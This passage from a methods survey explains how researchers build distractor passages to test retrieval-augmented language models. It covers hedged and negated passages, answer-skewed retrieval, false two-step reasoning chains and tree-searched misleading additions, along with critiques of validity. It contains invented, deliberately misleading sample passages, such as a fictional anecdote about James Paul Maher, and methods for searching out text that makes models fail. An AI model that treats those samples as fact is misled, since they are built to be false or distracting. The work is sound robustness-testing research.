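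A high Contriever score is weak evidence that a passage is good. Fayyaz and colleagues compared pairs of documents that differed only in their opening sentence. Both openings named the subject, but only one gave the answer. On average, plain Contriever scored the document without the answer higher. In 38.2% of Avigad and colleagues' sentence pairs, it preferred the sentence that named the expected answer but stated the wrong relation. For a question about a man's citizenship, such a sentence might give the country where he died. These results make it plausible that a retriever would return a linkage passage, but they also mean that the score cannot distinguish a well-made distractor from a paragraph that merely repeats the right names.

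The comparison with Wikipedia is further complicated because GPT-4 Turbo wrote one set of passages and people wrote the other. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on human-written passages and model-written versions with the same meaning, using 14 datasets. Plain Contriever favoured the human text on seven datasets and the model's text on seven. After the researchers fine-tuned it on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with passages marked as relevant, it favoured the model's text on 12. How much a generated passage's style contributes to its score thus depends on the version of the retriever, which a tester should record. A tester could also have GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the Wikipedia passages before scoring them, so that both sets are in the same model's wording.

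Style also affects the comparison between levels. The unrelated and partially related passages are Wikipedia chunks, some of which begin mid-sentence, while the related ones are fluent paragraphs written for the test. If the related passages mislead models more often, the most likely reason is that they are closer to the question, but better writing could contribute.

A tester with a particular RAG system in mind can add the generated passages to a copy of the system's document collection, run the questions, and count how many of the passages reach the prompt. This is a more direct check than comparing scores.

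### Questions lost along the way

Not every question survives the procedure. The counts fall as follows.

| Stage | PopQA | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial questions | 14,267 | 25,500 |
| After removing questions with many possible answers | 14,267 | 24,031 |
| After building the passages | 11,234 | 13,380 |

Building the passages eliminated 21% of the PopQA questions and 44% of the EntityQuestions questions that had passed the previous stage. Wu and colleagues attribute most of this loss to the partially related passage, for which they often found no suitable Wikipedia text. Some questions may also have been lost because GPT-4 Turbo returned null replies.

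The dropped questions are unlikely to be a random sample. A question is kept only if retrieval finds a passage that names its subject but omits its answer. Erving's long article yields such passages, about his family and his playing style. A village with a three-line article may have only one passage, which gives both its name and its region, so a question about its location is dropped. Earlier research cited by Avigad and colleagues also found that dense retrievers do worse on questions about less common people, places and things, which adds to the imbalance. The remaining sample therefore probably over-represents well-documented subjects and relations whose answers do not appear in every passage about the subject. Language models also tend to know well-documented subjects best. If firm knowledge makes a model harder to mislead, the test will underestimate how often distractors succeed with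 obscure subjects.

A later step makes the question sets differ more between models. The researchers keep a question for a model only if the model's answer from memory passes checks for consistency and support, which leaves 8,457 PopQA questions for GPT-4 Turbo but only 4,687 for Gemini Pro. Differences between two models' scores may partly reflect these different questions, unless the tester compares the models only on questions that are in both sets.

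Removing questions with many possible answers eliminated 1,469 questions from EntityQuestions but none from PopQA. This is puzzling because PopQA asks about occupations and genres, which often have several right answers. A tester who reuses the data should check these relations by hand or leave them out.

Generating the three types of passage requires only a subject, a second subject and a target wrong answer. A tester who doesn't need the partially related passage can therefore skip it and keep many of the questions it would have eliminated. In any design, publishing the number of questions for each relation before and after construction lets readers see what changed.

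### Worked example: James Paul Maher (author's illustration)

James Paul Maher was an American congressman, born in Brooklyn in 1865. According to a Wikipedia extract that Fayyaz and colleagues reproduce, he trained as a hatter, moved to Danbury, Connecticut, in 1887 and became treasurer of the hatters' union ten years later. The triple is (James Paul Maher, place of birth, Brooklyn), and the question is "In what city was James Paul Maher born?" Brooklyn was a separate city until 1898, so the tester should accept both "Brooklyn" and "New York City".

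Danbury is a good target wrong answer because Maher had a real connection with it. The second subject has to be someone born there, so this example uses the composer Charles Ives. A person chose both Danbury and Ives by hand, whereas Wu and colleagues would have used similarity scores.

A first attempt at misleading linkage might read:

> James Paul Maher was born in Danbury, Connecticut, a town with many hat shops. He took up the local trade and was working as a journeyman hatter by 1887. He never forgot Danbury, and its hatters followed his rise to Congress with pride.

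This draft fails because its first word makes it a false answer to the question. The annotation prompt in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates three useful checks: whether a passage contradicts the correct answer, whether it supports or implies the wrong one, and whether it contains the wrong answer word for word. The draft does all three. A distractor of this kind has to name Danbury, the wrong answer, but should not support or imply it or contradict the correct one.

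Deleting the opening clause is not enough. "Took up the local trade" still suggests a local boy, and "never forgot the town" suggests a home he had left. The wording in the Wikipedia extract, that he moved to Danbury in 1887, errs in the other direction, because a man who moves to a town at 21 was probably born somewhere else. The repaired version reports what he did there and leaves out how he came to be there:

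> In 1887 James Paul Maher worked as a journeyman hatter in Danbury, Connecticut, which was famous for its hats. He became treasurer of the United Hatters of North America in 1897 and later spent ten years in Congress.

Everything in this passage is true, so the tester can label it as a real connection. The common-characteristics passage is also true, though the likeness is thin:

> James Paul Maher and the composer Charles Ives each had two careers. Maher made hats before he entered Congress. Ives, who was born in Danbury, Connecticut, worked in insurance and wrote his symphonies in his spare time.

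The word "each" requires care in passages of this type. "Each came from a small town" would give information about Maher's birthplace, while a mention of two careers would not.

For the anecdote, the dinner, the band and the hat are all invented:

> Hatters used to tell a story about James Paul Maher at a union dinner in Danbury, Connecticut. The band played a march by Charles Ives, who was born in the city, and Maher liked it so much that he threw the conductor his hat. The conductor wore it for the rest of the evening.

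The tester should record that the episode is fictional but Ives's birthplace is real. The three passages are also safe to use together. They place Maher in Danbury twice and Ives's birth there twice, but none links Maher's birth to Ives's, so Maher's birthplace can't be inferred from them.

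## Generating hedged statements, false reasoning chains and searched additions

Wu and colleagues' prompt bans any claim or hint about where Erving was born. Three other groups put fewer restrictions on the model that wrote the passage. Amiraz and colleagues let it give a wrong answer to the question, as long as it also denied or cast doubt on that answer. Bhuiya and colleagues had it answer a slightly different question. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Focus*, had it add one sentence after another until the tested model failed.

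### Four types of generated passage

Amiraz and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write four types of passage, with a separate prompt for each. In every prompt, they gave Claude the question, the correct answers and two worked examples, and asked for a short title and three or four sentences that contained none of the correct answers. One of the worked examples is about the length of the Amazon River, where the recorded answer is 6,400 km.

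| Type | What the passage does | Amazon example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | Moves from the question to a similar subject and gives facts about that | The Nile is longer, at over 6,650 km |
| Hypothetical | Describes an imagined or past situation in which the answer would differ | About 11 million years ago, the river was no more than 500 km long |
| Negation | Gives a wrong answer and marks it as wrong | An article with several errors put the length at over 8,000 km |
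| Modal statement | Gives a wrong answer and marks it as conjecture | In the 1700s, experts estimated about 5,100 km |

"Modal" refers to words such as "may" and "might", which mark a statement as uncertain. In the last three types, the passage gives a length for the right river but qualifies it with a date, a denial or a doubt. A model that answers "5,100 km" has identified the right subject and relation but missed the qualification. Wu and colleagues' passages test for other confusions, so using both collections covers more kinds of error.

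The types overlap. The estimate from the 1700s would also fit the hypothetical type, which includes past situations. Claude wrote the passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a modal statement, but the passage calls the film's link to the song a misconception, as a negation would. An example in the related-topic prompt is about the city where the Petronas towers stand, and its passage mentions a ticket agency with its main offices in Rome, which is close to a misleading linkage. Anyone who wants to compare the types should therefore relabel the finished passages by what they contain.

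A passage can also assert an unrequested wrong answer. One question asks who started the rhyme "Roses are red, violets are blue", and the recorded answer is Edmund Spenser. The negation passage rejects Shakespeare, Byron and Chaucer as the author, but it also says, without any disclaimer, that the earliest romantic verses comparing flowers came from French poetry, particularly that of Pierre de Ronsard. Llama-3.1-8B answered Ronsard even though its prompt also included the gold passage. Because the model gave the asserted name instead of one of the three rejected names, the error looks more like reliance on a false source than a failure to notice a "not".

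The prompts let Claude choose which wrong answer a passage supports, but the output has no field for recording it. A tester can therefore count wrong answers but cannot easily count how often a model switches to the one the passage supports. Asking the generator to return that answer in its own field, alongside the title and text, would fix this with almost no extra work.

### The distracting effect

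To compare passages with one another, Amiraz and colleagues needed a score that did not depend on a target. They show the model a question and one irrelevant passage, and instruct it to answer from the passage alone and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is not there. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is the probability that the model does not abstain:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

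A passage's distracting effect is 1 minus the probability the model gives to "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.9 means an effect of 0.1. The researchers place "NO-RESPONSE" in the answer position, run the model once without generating any text, and read off the probability it assigned to the phrase's first token (a token is a word or a piece of one). This takes little compute, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

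The score assumes that the model follows the instruction to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often answers regardless of what the passage contains, so almost every passage appears maximally distracting. Testing a few unrelated passages, such as the sentence about Messi in the Greece example, would reveal the problem, because a model that follows the instruction should score near zero on them.

The score also counts any answer as distraction, even a correct one from memory, so answering Spenser from memory scores the same as answering Ronsard. Amiraz and colleagues reply that this affects all passages for a question about equally, and they use the score to rank passages for the same question. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but not of the fixed cut-offs they use later, where a passage above 0.8 counts as hard and one below 0.2 as weak. A very familiar question could raise a mildly distracting passage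 above a cut-off.

Another assumption is that the passage is irrelevant. One question is when the series *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the recorded answer is April 2005. The search system returned a passage saying that a later dubbed version aired on that channel on 29 September 2007. The passage's distracting effect was 1.00 for all seven models tested. But a person told to answer from that passage alone might well give the 2007 date too. The filter for relevant passages checks only for the correct answer, so it did not remove this one.

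The seven models largely agreed on which passages were more distracting, and Amiraz and colleagues argue that the effect depends mostly on the passage. However, scores for the same passage can differ widely between models. The passage about *Smokey and the Bandit II* scored 1.00 for Falcon-3-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for Llama-3.3-70B. A tester can probably use another model's ranking to choose passages, but a passage that is hard for a small model may not be hard for a large one.

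Where probabilities are unavailable, a tester can count refusals. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) did this with legal questions and ten passages that did not support an answer. Models refused 95.0% of the time when the passages were random, but only 76.8% when Contriever had retrieved them and 74.0% when BM25 had. The gap fits the finding of Amiraz and colleagues that irrelevant passages which a search system mistakenly retrieves also tend to distract the reader model.

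### Retrieving away from the answer

Amiraz and colleagues also changed the search itself. Many of the documents that an ordinary dense retriever returns contain the answer and are useless as distractors. Their answer-skewed retriever subtracts the vector of the correct answer, a, from that of the question before searching:

E(q, a) = E(q) − λE(a)

The number λ sets how strongly the search avoids the answer. When the similarity score is a dot product, a document's new score is its similarity to the question minus λ times its similarity to the answer. If the answer to a question about airbags is the 1970s, a document about airbags that discusses the 1970s would lose more points than one that discusses another decade.

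With λ at 0.5, the search returned almost the same documents as the original search. With λ at 2, it drifted off topic and the average distracting effect fell to 0.08, so the researchers used 1. They also tried removing only the part of the question's vector that pointed in the direction of the answer. The results were similar, but they kept plain subtraction because it more often found a passage that was more distracting than any other method's.

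For the question of when a car first had an airbag, the skewed search with a reranker returned a passage about the Porsche 944 Turbo, which in 1987 became the first car with airbags for both driver and passenger as standard equipment. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 1987, even though its prompt also contained the gold passage. The returned passage is true, but the answer disregards the condition that the airbags were standard for both driver and passenger. Searching a large collection sometimes turns up such passages without the specific request a generator would need.

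### Which passages distract most

The comparison tested eight methods on 4,700 questions from four collections. The methods were standard and skewed retrieval, each with and without a reranker, and the four generated types. Each method contributed one passage per question. For Llama-3.1-8B, reranked standard retrieval won most often but lost to another method on about 48% of the questions. The results for the other models were similar.

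Among the generated types, modal statements had the highest average distracting effect and related-topic passages the lowest. Negations and hypotheticals fell between them, and each was the most distracting choice for some questions. Passages found by skewed retrieval had a low distracting effect on average, so the method is useful for adding variety rather than for finding more distracting passages.

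A modal statement, which says that something "may" be true, gives a reader with no other information a reason to believe it. In one example from Amiraz and colleagues, the passage says that the Egyptians may have built the pyramids with a sloping embankment of brick, earth and sand. A hedged hypothesis is about the best answer any source could offer to such a question, so a model that repeats it has not obviously made a mistake, even if it should have kept the "may". Repeating a hedged claim is better evidence of distraction when the question asks for a settled fact, such as a birthplace or a date.

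Retrieval's lead may partly have a similar cause, since some retrieved passages, like the one about *One Piece*, come close to answering the question. Anyone repeating the comparison could first apply the sufficient-context test to all eight sets of passages, then see how much of the lead remains.

Amiraz and colleagues then checked that the score predicts errors when the right answer is also available. They took questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and put the gold passage in the prompt alone, with a weak distractor, or with a hard one. They ran both orders of the two passages and averaged the results. Hard distractors lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, lost the least, falling from 81.1% to 75.2%, while Falcon-3-3B fell from 78.5% to 67.1%. Weak distractors lowered accuracy by between half a point and about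 five points.

This is good evidence for the score, because abstaining on a useless passage is a different task from preferring a gold passage to a misleading one. It is weaker evidence about the four generated types, because the hard group mixed passages from all eight methods.

Generated passages may also behave differently alongside real documents. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) generated conflicting, adversarial and negated passages, mixed them with the documents a search had returned, and reranked them all to see where the generated passages placed. The same check suits any tester who plans to add hedged passages to a working system. In the same work, changing one document in a prompt that could otherwise support an answer lowered accuracy, with clear drops for conflicting and adversarial text.

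### False reasoning chains

A hedged passage contains its wrong answer in one place. Bhuiya and colleagues spread theirs over two paragraphs, so that a model has to combine them to go wrong. They worked with HotpotQA, the collection of two-step questions that Jiang and Bansal had used for AddDoc. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The procedure runs as follows:

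1. Split the question in two, using sub-questions that earlier researchers had already written. The first asks which arena the team used for its home games. The second asks how many people that arena, the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, can seat.
2. Find a detail to change. A grammar parser identifies what the sub-question asks for, in this case an arena, and leaves it alone. It then looks for words that modify the other parts of the sentence, such as "home".
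3. Replace the detail. If it is a name, GPT-4 invents another of the same type. If it is an ordinary word, a smaller language model called RoBERTa proposes ten words for the gap, and a filter keeps those that differ enough in meaning and still fit the sentence. "Home" becomes "playoff".
4. Blank out the arena's name in the second sub-question, so that it refers to whatever answer the first one receives.
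5. Have GPT-4 invent an answer to each altered sub-question and write a paragraph around it. One paragraph has the team playing its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena. The other gives the Maple Leaf Arena 4,500 places.
6. Put the two paragraphs into the prompt in place of two irrelevant ones. Both gold paragraphs stay, and the prompt still has ten paragraphs in total.

The researchers changed modifiers rather than nouns because a new noun often made the question nonsensical. They told GPT-4 to use invented names, avoid contradicting the gold paragraphs, and write 75 to 100 words in an encyclopedic tone. Replacing paragraphs instead of adding them is a sensible control, since a longer prompt might lower the scores by itself.

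The altered detail makes the false chain irrelevant, but more clearly for some questions than for others. Another question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game developed by Bally Midway. The false chain describes Jonathan Fields's remake of a 1983 Atari game, and GPT-4 answered with his name. The chain plainly does not apply, since Atari is not Bally Midway. The word "playoff" rules out the Maple Leaf Arena less clearly. Hockey teams usually play some playoff games at home, so a careful reader might wonder whether it is a second home arena. The researchers' manual checks and a small user study found few outright contradictions, but this kind of doubt is different from a contradiction.

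All the models lost accuracy. The table gives F1 scores and then the points lost under different conditions, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | F1 before and after | Two false paragraphs | Four false paragraphs | Linked | Unlinked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 to 33.8 | 11 | 15 | 15 | 7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 to 48.4 | 18 | 25 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 to 53.2 | 12 | 21 | 16 | 13 |
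| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 to 52.7 | 21 | 35 | 24 | 25 |

GPT-3.5 had the best score without the false paragraphs and lost the most when they were present. GPT-4's score fell from 87.1 to 79.9 with two false paragraphs and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four, though the researchers tested it on only 250 examples because of the cost. GPT-4 had written those paragraphs itself, so a model that can write a false reasoning chain can still be misled by one.

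Four paragraphs did more harm than two for every model, but less than twice as much. The comparison is rough because the two conditions used different questions. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, found a stronger version of this pattern in very long prompts. They held the length fixed and varied the share of hard distractors (retrieved passages on the right topic that lacked the answer), mixed with filler or random text. In one setting with 128,000 tokens, the first tenth of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss for Qwen2.5-7B. A tenth of such a prompt is around a hundred passages, so the figure cannot be applied to a prompt with ten paragraphs. Even so, testers need to report how many distractors each prompt held, and should not extrapolate linearly from one number to another.

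The linked and unlinked columns test whether models fail because they follow a false reasoning chain. Linked paragraphs come from the same altered question and together lead to an answer, while unlinked paragraphs come from different altered questions and share no invented name. Breaking the chain reduced the performance loss for the two Llama models and Mixtral, most of all for Llama-2-13B, but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5. Even where breaking the chain helped, unlinked paragraphs caused roughly half or more of the loss that linked ones did, so a good part of the effect comes from similar-looking text and not from the chain.

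The researchers also tried generating every false paragraph from the second sub-question. In the hockey example, these would all be about the capacity of some arena. All four models lost fewer points this way, with GPT-3.5 losing 16 instead of 24. False text about the first step therefore lowers scores further, whether or not it connects with the rest of the false text. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on HotpotQA instead lost more when all the false text resembled the final answer, as one would expect of a model that matches words.

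The same work also tested AddDoc, which no longer lowered scores. On 2,000 AddDoc examples, Llama-2-13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, Mixtral stayed at 58.0 and Llama-2-70B went from 53.9 to 54.6. In 2019, AddDoc had lowered a standard model's score by more than 15 points. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that large language models do not rely on simple word overlap as their predecessors did. AddDoc's odd combinations of names may also have become easy to dismiss.

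A flat score on an old test is weak evidence that a model ignores distractors, because the distractors may just as well be out of date. The generated chains caused large losses for the same three models. Later generators take a similar approach. *Lost in the Noise*, for example, uses a prompt to generate long documents that echo a problem's surface details, its typical pitfalls or a line of reasoning that nearly works.

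### Searching for additions that work

The methods so far generate a passage without using the tested model's responses. Huang and colleagues use those responses to guide a search for misleading text. Their questions are multiple-choice, and they place the added text around the question rather than in a retrieved document. One question asks which of four things is made of minerals: alcohol, electricity, car engines or Stonehenge. The search added a sentence before the question about complex machines relying on minerals for their components, and one after it about fermentation. Llama-3.1-8B then changed its answer from Stonehenge, which was correct, to car engines.

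The aim is to find the addition ΔQ that makes the tested model's accuracy on the altered question, Q′ = Q + ΔQ, as low as possible, under two constraints:

- A language model must judge that the addition leaves the correct answer unchanged.
- The altered question may be at most ten times as long as the original.

A writer model proposes the additions. Its prompt contains the question and one wrong option and asks for a single sentence that makes the option seem plausible without naming it too obviously or contradicting the correct answer. A tree search then decides which attempts to develop:

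1. The writer produces one altered question for each wrong option.
2. The search discards any that break a constraint and asks for replacements.
3. The tested model answers each remaining version five times. The share of correct answers is its success rate, r.
4. A version with a success rate of zero counts as a success for the search and goes into the results.
5. The other versions join a queue. The search takes the one with the highest value, and the writer adds further sentences to it.

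The search gives up on a branch when the model answers all its new versions correctly every time. It also stops once a branch has produced enough successes. The value that orders the queue is

V = exp(α/r) × depth^(−γ)

where depth is the number of steps from the original question. With the researchers' settings, α = 2 and γ = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Correct answers out of five | Value at depth 1 | Value at depth 3 |
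|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 28 | 9 |
| 2 | 148 | 49 |
| 1 | 22,026 | 7,342 |

The exponential term gives priority to questions that the model is close to failing. A version that the model answers correctly only once in five tries comes before all others, however deep it is in the tree. The depth penalty mostly affects the order of versions that the model still answers well.

This guidance has a modest effect. In one test, the search caused complete failure on 59% of questions with the full value function, 57% without the depth penalty, and 53% without the success rate. The search apparently works mostly because it makes many attempts.

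In the largest experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote misleading text for 1,200 questions from four collections and was also tested on them. Six other models then answered the altered questions. Accuracy fell by about 45 percentage points on average across the seven models and four collections, but the drops varied widely. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.7% to 22.8% on OpenbookQA, which covers elementary science, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 84.0% to 73.4% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

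Length explains little of the drop in accuracy. On a smaller sample, where average accuracy was 84.3%, rewriting the questions at ten times their length lowered it to 75.7%. Text that Claude 3.5 Sonnet added in response to a single prompt, with no search, lowered it to 77.4%. The searched additions lowered it to 32.3%, but a different model wrote them, so the search may not account for the whole difference.

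### Why a searched worst case is not a failure rate

The 45-point figure comes from a search that keeps the worst of many additions to each question, so it does not mean that irrelevant text spoils nearly half of a model's answers. Suppose that any one addition has a 10% chance of making a model fail on a question, and that the chances are independent. A tester who tries one addition per question will see failures on 10% of questions, while a tester who tries twenty and keeps the worst will see the same model fail on 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Real additions to one question resemble each other, so the true rise would be smaller, but the failure rate would still depend on how many additions the tester tried.

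Selecting questions based on a small number of answers adds another source of error. A model that is right half the time will fail all five tries about 3% of the time by chance, and a search that tests many altered questions will collect such cases. The results suggest this happened. The published algorithm returns altered questions that GPT-4o-mini failed in all five tries, but GPT-4o-mini answered 16% to 26% of them correctly when the researchers tested it again.

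The algorithm also drops questions for which no addition works and keeps those that the model fails every time without an addition. If the reported accuracies are based on that output, the "before" and "after" figures describe different sets of questions, and the drop in accuracy overstates the effect of the additions. A variant of the method uses a classifier to pick questions that are easy to disturb, which raised the success rate from 59% to 82%. This saves money when the goal is to collect failures, but the resulting success rate is useless as an estimate for questions in general.

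Some of the additions are also relevant to the question. One question asks how coffee affects growth, and the correct option is that it has no effect. The added text reports studies suggesting that too much caffeine in adolescence may interfere with bone density and therefore growth. This is evidence against the correct option, and a search that rewards additions for making a model fail will favour such sentences whenever the judging model accepts them.

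In *EXCISE*, Hong, Son and colleagues (2026) made it possible to see how much selecting among generated sentences contributes. They added one sentence to each of 1,273 medical exam questions. The sentence either gives a medical detail about someone other than the patient or uses a medical term as a joke or metaphor. In one case, the patient's aunt mentions her parrot's teardrop-shaped feathers, and Llama-3.1-8B changes its answer from smudge cells to teardrop cells. GPT-OSS-120B wrote up to eight candidate sentences for each wrong option. For each question, the researchers kept the sentence that most increased the same model's preference for a wrong option over the correct one.

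Nine other models lost 19 to 32 points on the selected sentences. Their losses were 9 to 20 points smaller on an earlier benchmark that used the same two kinds of sentence without this selection. A cleaner comparison draws on the same pool of candidates. Choosing the most promising wrong option instead of a random one, and then choosing the most damaging wording, each lowered scores by 3.5 to 6.1 points for the two models examined. Selection explains part of the damage, and random sentences from the same writer caused much of the rest.

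Jia and Liang's milder variant of AddSent avoided this kind of selection. A tester who runs a search can avoid it too by drawing one addition per question at random from the writer's first attempts and counting every question. The result is the failure rate for text a particular model writes when asked to distract. Measuring the rate for ordinary documents would require a sample of them.

### Choosing among the methods

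The methods differ in what they require as well as in what they reveal.

| Method | Best suited to | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged passages, Amiraz and colleagues | Finding out whether a model keeps track of denials, doubts and dates | A settled correct answer |
| False chains, Bhuiya and colleagues | Testing systems that combine facts from several documents | Two-step questions already split into parts |
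| Searched additions, Huang and colleagues | Finding failures to study or repair | Many calls to the tested model |

Reranked retrieval is the natural starting point for testing a RAG system in use, and generated hedged statements can be added where retrieval finds no suitable passages. The hardest passage in the combined pool can then be selected by its distracting effect. Because this again selects a worst case, the test should also include a random passage from the same pool.

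False chains are worth the extra preparation when the system is meant to combine information across documents. Including an unlinked version of each pair helps testers tell whether a model followed the chain or only responded to similar text. Without that version, a tester might have attributed GPT-3.5's losses to faulty reasoning.

A search can prove that a damaging addition exists for a given question, which is what a developer needs when looking for weaknesses. Amiraz and colleagues and Huang and colleagues also used their hardest examples for training. Searched additions are a poor basis for ranking models if the search targeted one of those models. GPT-4o-mini, the search's target, lost 57 points on average, compared with 32 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the choice of target. Selecting the additions with a model that isn't being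 ranked, as Hong and colleagues did, removes this bias.

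## Checking that the passages are valid

Generators do not always follow their instructions, as the passages about Åkerö Castle and "Roses are red" showed. If such a passage stays in the test, a model that reads it correctly may be counted as distracted. Test builders therefore need to check the finished passages. Running the automatic checks first and keeping human readers for the remaining cases takes the least work.

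### Searching for the correct answer

The first fault to check for is a passage that reveals the correct answer. To catch this, Amiraz and colleagues use a filter that combines a word search with an entailment model. The model tests whether the passage entails that the recorded answer is the answer to the question.

The word search needs a list of alternative names. For example, Wikipedia gives the birthplace of the entomologist Alfred Jefferis Turner as Canton, now called Guangzhou. Short answers such as "May" or "4" cause false matches because they appear by chance in many paragraphs, and matching whole words helps only a little. The entailment model can recognise a paraphrase, but it also makes mistakes, so a person should label a sample of passages and compare the results.

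This check is harder for developers who train retrievers, because they often know which passages someone has marked as relevant but not what the answer is. One remedy is to discard any unmarked passage with a very high similarity score. That would not work for a distractor test, which needs those passages.

### Wrong answers and contradictions

That filter lets through "Julius Erving was born in Baltimore", so the builder should run the entailment model again with Baltimore in the hypothesis. The model should classify the paragraph about Erving's memorable game there as not entailing that hypothesis. A person should review borderline results.

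Each passage meant to contradict the correct answer should also be compared with the full gold passage, not just the short answer. The wrong date for Åkerö Castle, for example, conflicts with the building's history but not with the short answer, which is only the founder's name.

Bhuiya and colleagues made this comparison by hand. They had produced 547 examples by replacing a name in the question and 132 by replacing an ordinary word, such as changing "home" games to "playoff" games. They found no contradictions in a random 100 of the first group. They read all 132 of the second group and discarded 13, about 10%, because each had at least one contradictory false paragraph. This difference makes sense because replacing a name usually moves the paragraph to another subject, while replacing an adjective keeps the real team and adds another claim about it.

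A clean sample of 100 does not prove that all 547 examples are clean. If 3% of them were faulty, a random sample of 100 would still show no faults about one time in twenty, so about 16 faulty examples could remain. That is too few to explain the models' performance losses. Bhuiya and colleagues say they cannot formally guarantee that the passages contain no contradictions.

### Whether the answer would change

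A passage can be consistent with the gold passage and still change the correct answer. Suppose the question is which follow-up tasks are still open on a project. An added email that mentions one more open task doesn't contradict the gold passage, but it makes the recorded answer incomplete. This can happen with any question about a total, a list, or the latest or largest item.

Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, reduce the risk by the order in which they work. Their system invents a workplace project that lasts several months and involves more than twenty employees. A language model writes a daily log of the project, then questions and answers based on the log. Only after the answers are fixed does it write the emails that the tested system will search, and these may add detail but may not alter an answer. The distractors come last. There are three kinds:

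- Routine messages, such as out-of-office replies and IT maintenance notices.
- Threads in which someone makes a mistake and someone then corrects it. The system builds these from a real message sent shortly before the date of the question.
- Messages from another team that uses similar terms, such as "Dashboard 2.0" where the question concerns the "Reporting Dashboard".

Setting the answers first gives the builder a fixed reference, but a later message can still change an answer. A model therefore compares the correction threads and the other team's messages with the original answer, and the system accepts only those that leave it unchanged.

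Routine messages are exempt from this check because they make no claims about the project. That exemption seems too broad, because one of the standard questions is what an employee should focus on today, and a notice telling staff to move their files before a server shuts down might well belong in the answer. Correction threads each end with the truth, so they may support the correct answer, and a tester should report them separately from ordinary distractors.

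The model checking the passages can also be distracted. If it answers the question incorrectly after reading the distractor, the passage may have changed the correct answer or may only have misled the checker. Throwing out every such passage would remove the best distractors from the test. It is safer to show the checker the correct answer, ask whether the answer and the passage can both be true, and have a person read whatever it rejects. For their other quality checks, Sutradhar and colleagues keep the critic's prompt separate from the generator's, and use separate model calls where possible, so that a model is less likely to approve its own output. A critic from a different developer would be a stronger safeguard.

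### Questions with more than one reading

None of these checks catches an ambiguous question such as Wu and colleagues' "Who was the screenwriter for The Man?", where the distractors can change which film the question refers to. With the same material in the prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the target wrong answer, Gore Vidal, when given a list of options. It gave its memory answer, Jim Piddock, when answering in its own words, and was unsure when asked to judge a statement true or false.

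Wu and colleagues use the example to show that the format of a question matters. But the options also left out Rod Serling, who wrote a 1972 political drama of the same name. A model that took the question to be about that drama could choose only Piddock, Vidal or "I'm not sure".

To find such cases, the builder can ask a person or a model which film, person or place the question refers to, once with the distractor and once without. If the answers differ, the question needs a year or a short description, and the generator should write new passages. Short titles and common names are good ones to check first, because the question templates insert only a name.

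The gold passage can also be ambiguous. In Bhuiya and colleagues' question about how many people an ice hockey arena can seat, the gold passage gives a capacity of 4,000, of which 3,677 are seats. A model that answers "4,000" is wrong, but it has not followed the distractor, which gave 4,500.

### Testing the passages on people

If a passage misleads careful readers as well as models, it may be evidence for the wrong answer, or the question may be unclear. Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 of their questions to five people with at least a college-level education. They saw the relevant lines from the gold and false paragraphs, chose an answer from four or five options, and said whether the two sources contradicted each other.

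The five participants answered 70.6% of the questions correctly on average. Pooling their votes on each question gave a score of 84.6%, and at least one participant was right on 95.9% of the questions. At most two participants reported a contradiction in any one question, which happened for five questions. The researchers reread those five and confirmed a contradiction in one.

They conclude that the false paragraphs are not an issue for people, but the scores are not strong enough evidence for that. The 95.9% is a generous measure, because at least one of five people guessing at random among four options would be right 76% of the time. The 70.6% is low for readers who saw only the relevant lines, although some of the shortfall comes from a rule that counted an answer as wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction. Above all, nobody answered the questions without the false lines,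 so the study cannot show how many errors those lines caused. Jia and Liang made that comparison for their added sentences, which lowered human scores only slightly.

A test builder needs only two groups of readers to compare answers with and without distractors. One group sees the first half of the questions with distractors and the second half without, and the other group sees the reverse.

### Rules that limit what the generator can write

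Another approach is to restrict the generator so tightly that a passage can hardly affect the answer. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, tested whether calculators and search tools help models when the prompt contains distracting text. In one arithmetic problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the question asks for her total. GPT-4o-mini added sentences about what the researchers call a parallel entity, meaning another person who does something similar. One of them is "Marcus sold clips to a different group of customers last summer." The main rules in the prompt were:

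- Every sentence must contain a word or phrase that separates it from the problem, such as "another", "elsewhere" or "unrelated".
- No sentence may contain a number.
- The people must have invented names.
- The sentences may share the problem's topic but may not restate its facts or use hedging words such as "might".

The rules work here because the question names Natalia, so Marcus's sales cannot count toward her total, and a sentence without a number contains nothing for the solver to add. If the question asked only how many clips were sold, Marcus's sales might count.

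A simple word search could confirm that each sentence follows the first two rules. The published procedure skips this check and inserts each sentence as soon as GPT-4o-mini has written it. The same study's hedged sentences show why a check is worthwhile. Their prompt forbids numbers and any paraphrase of the problem, yet one printed example, "Some say the May sales might be about half," repeats a fact the solver needs.

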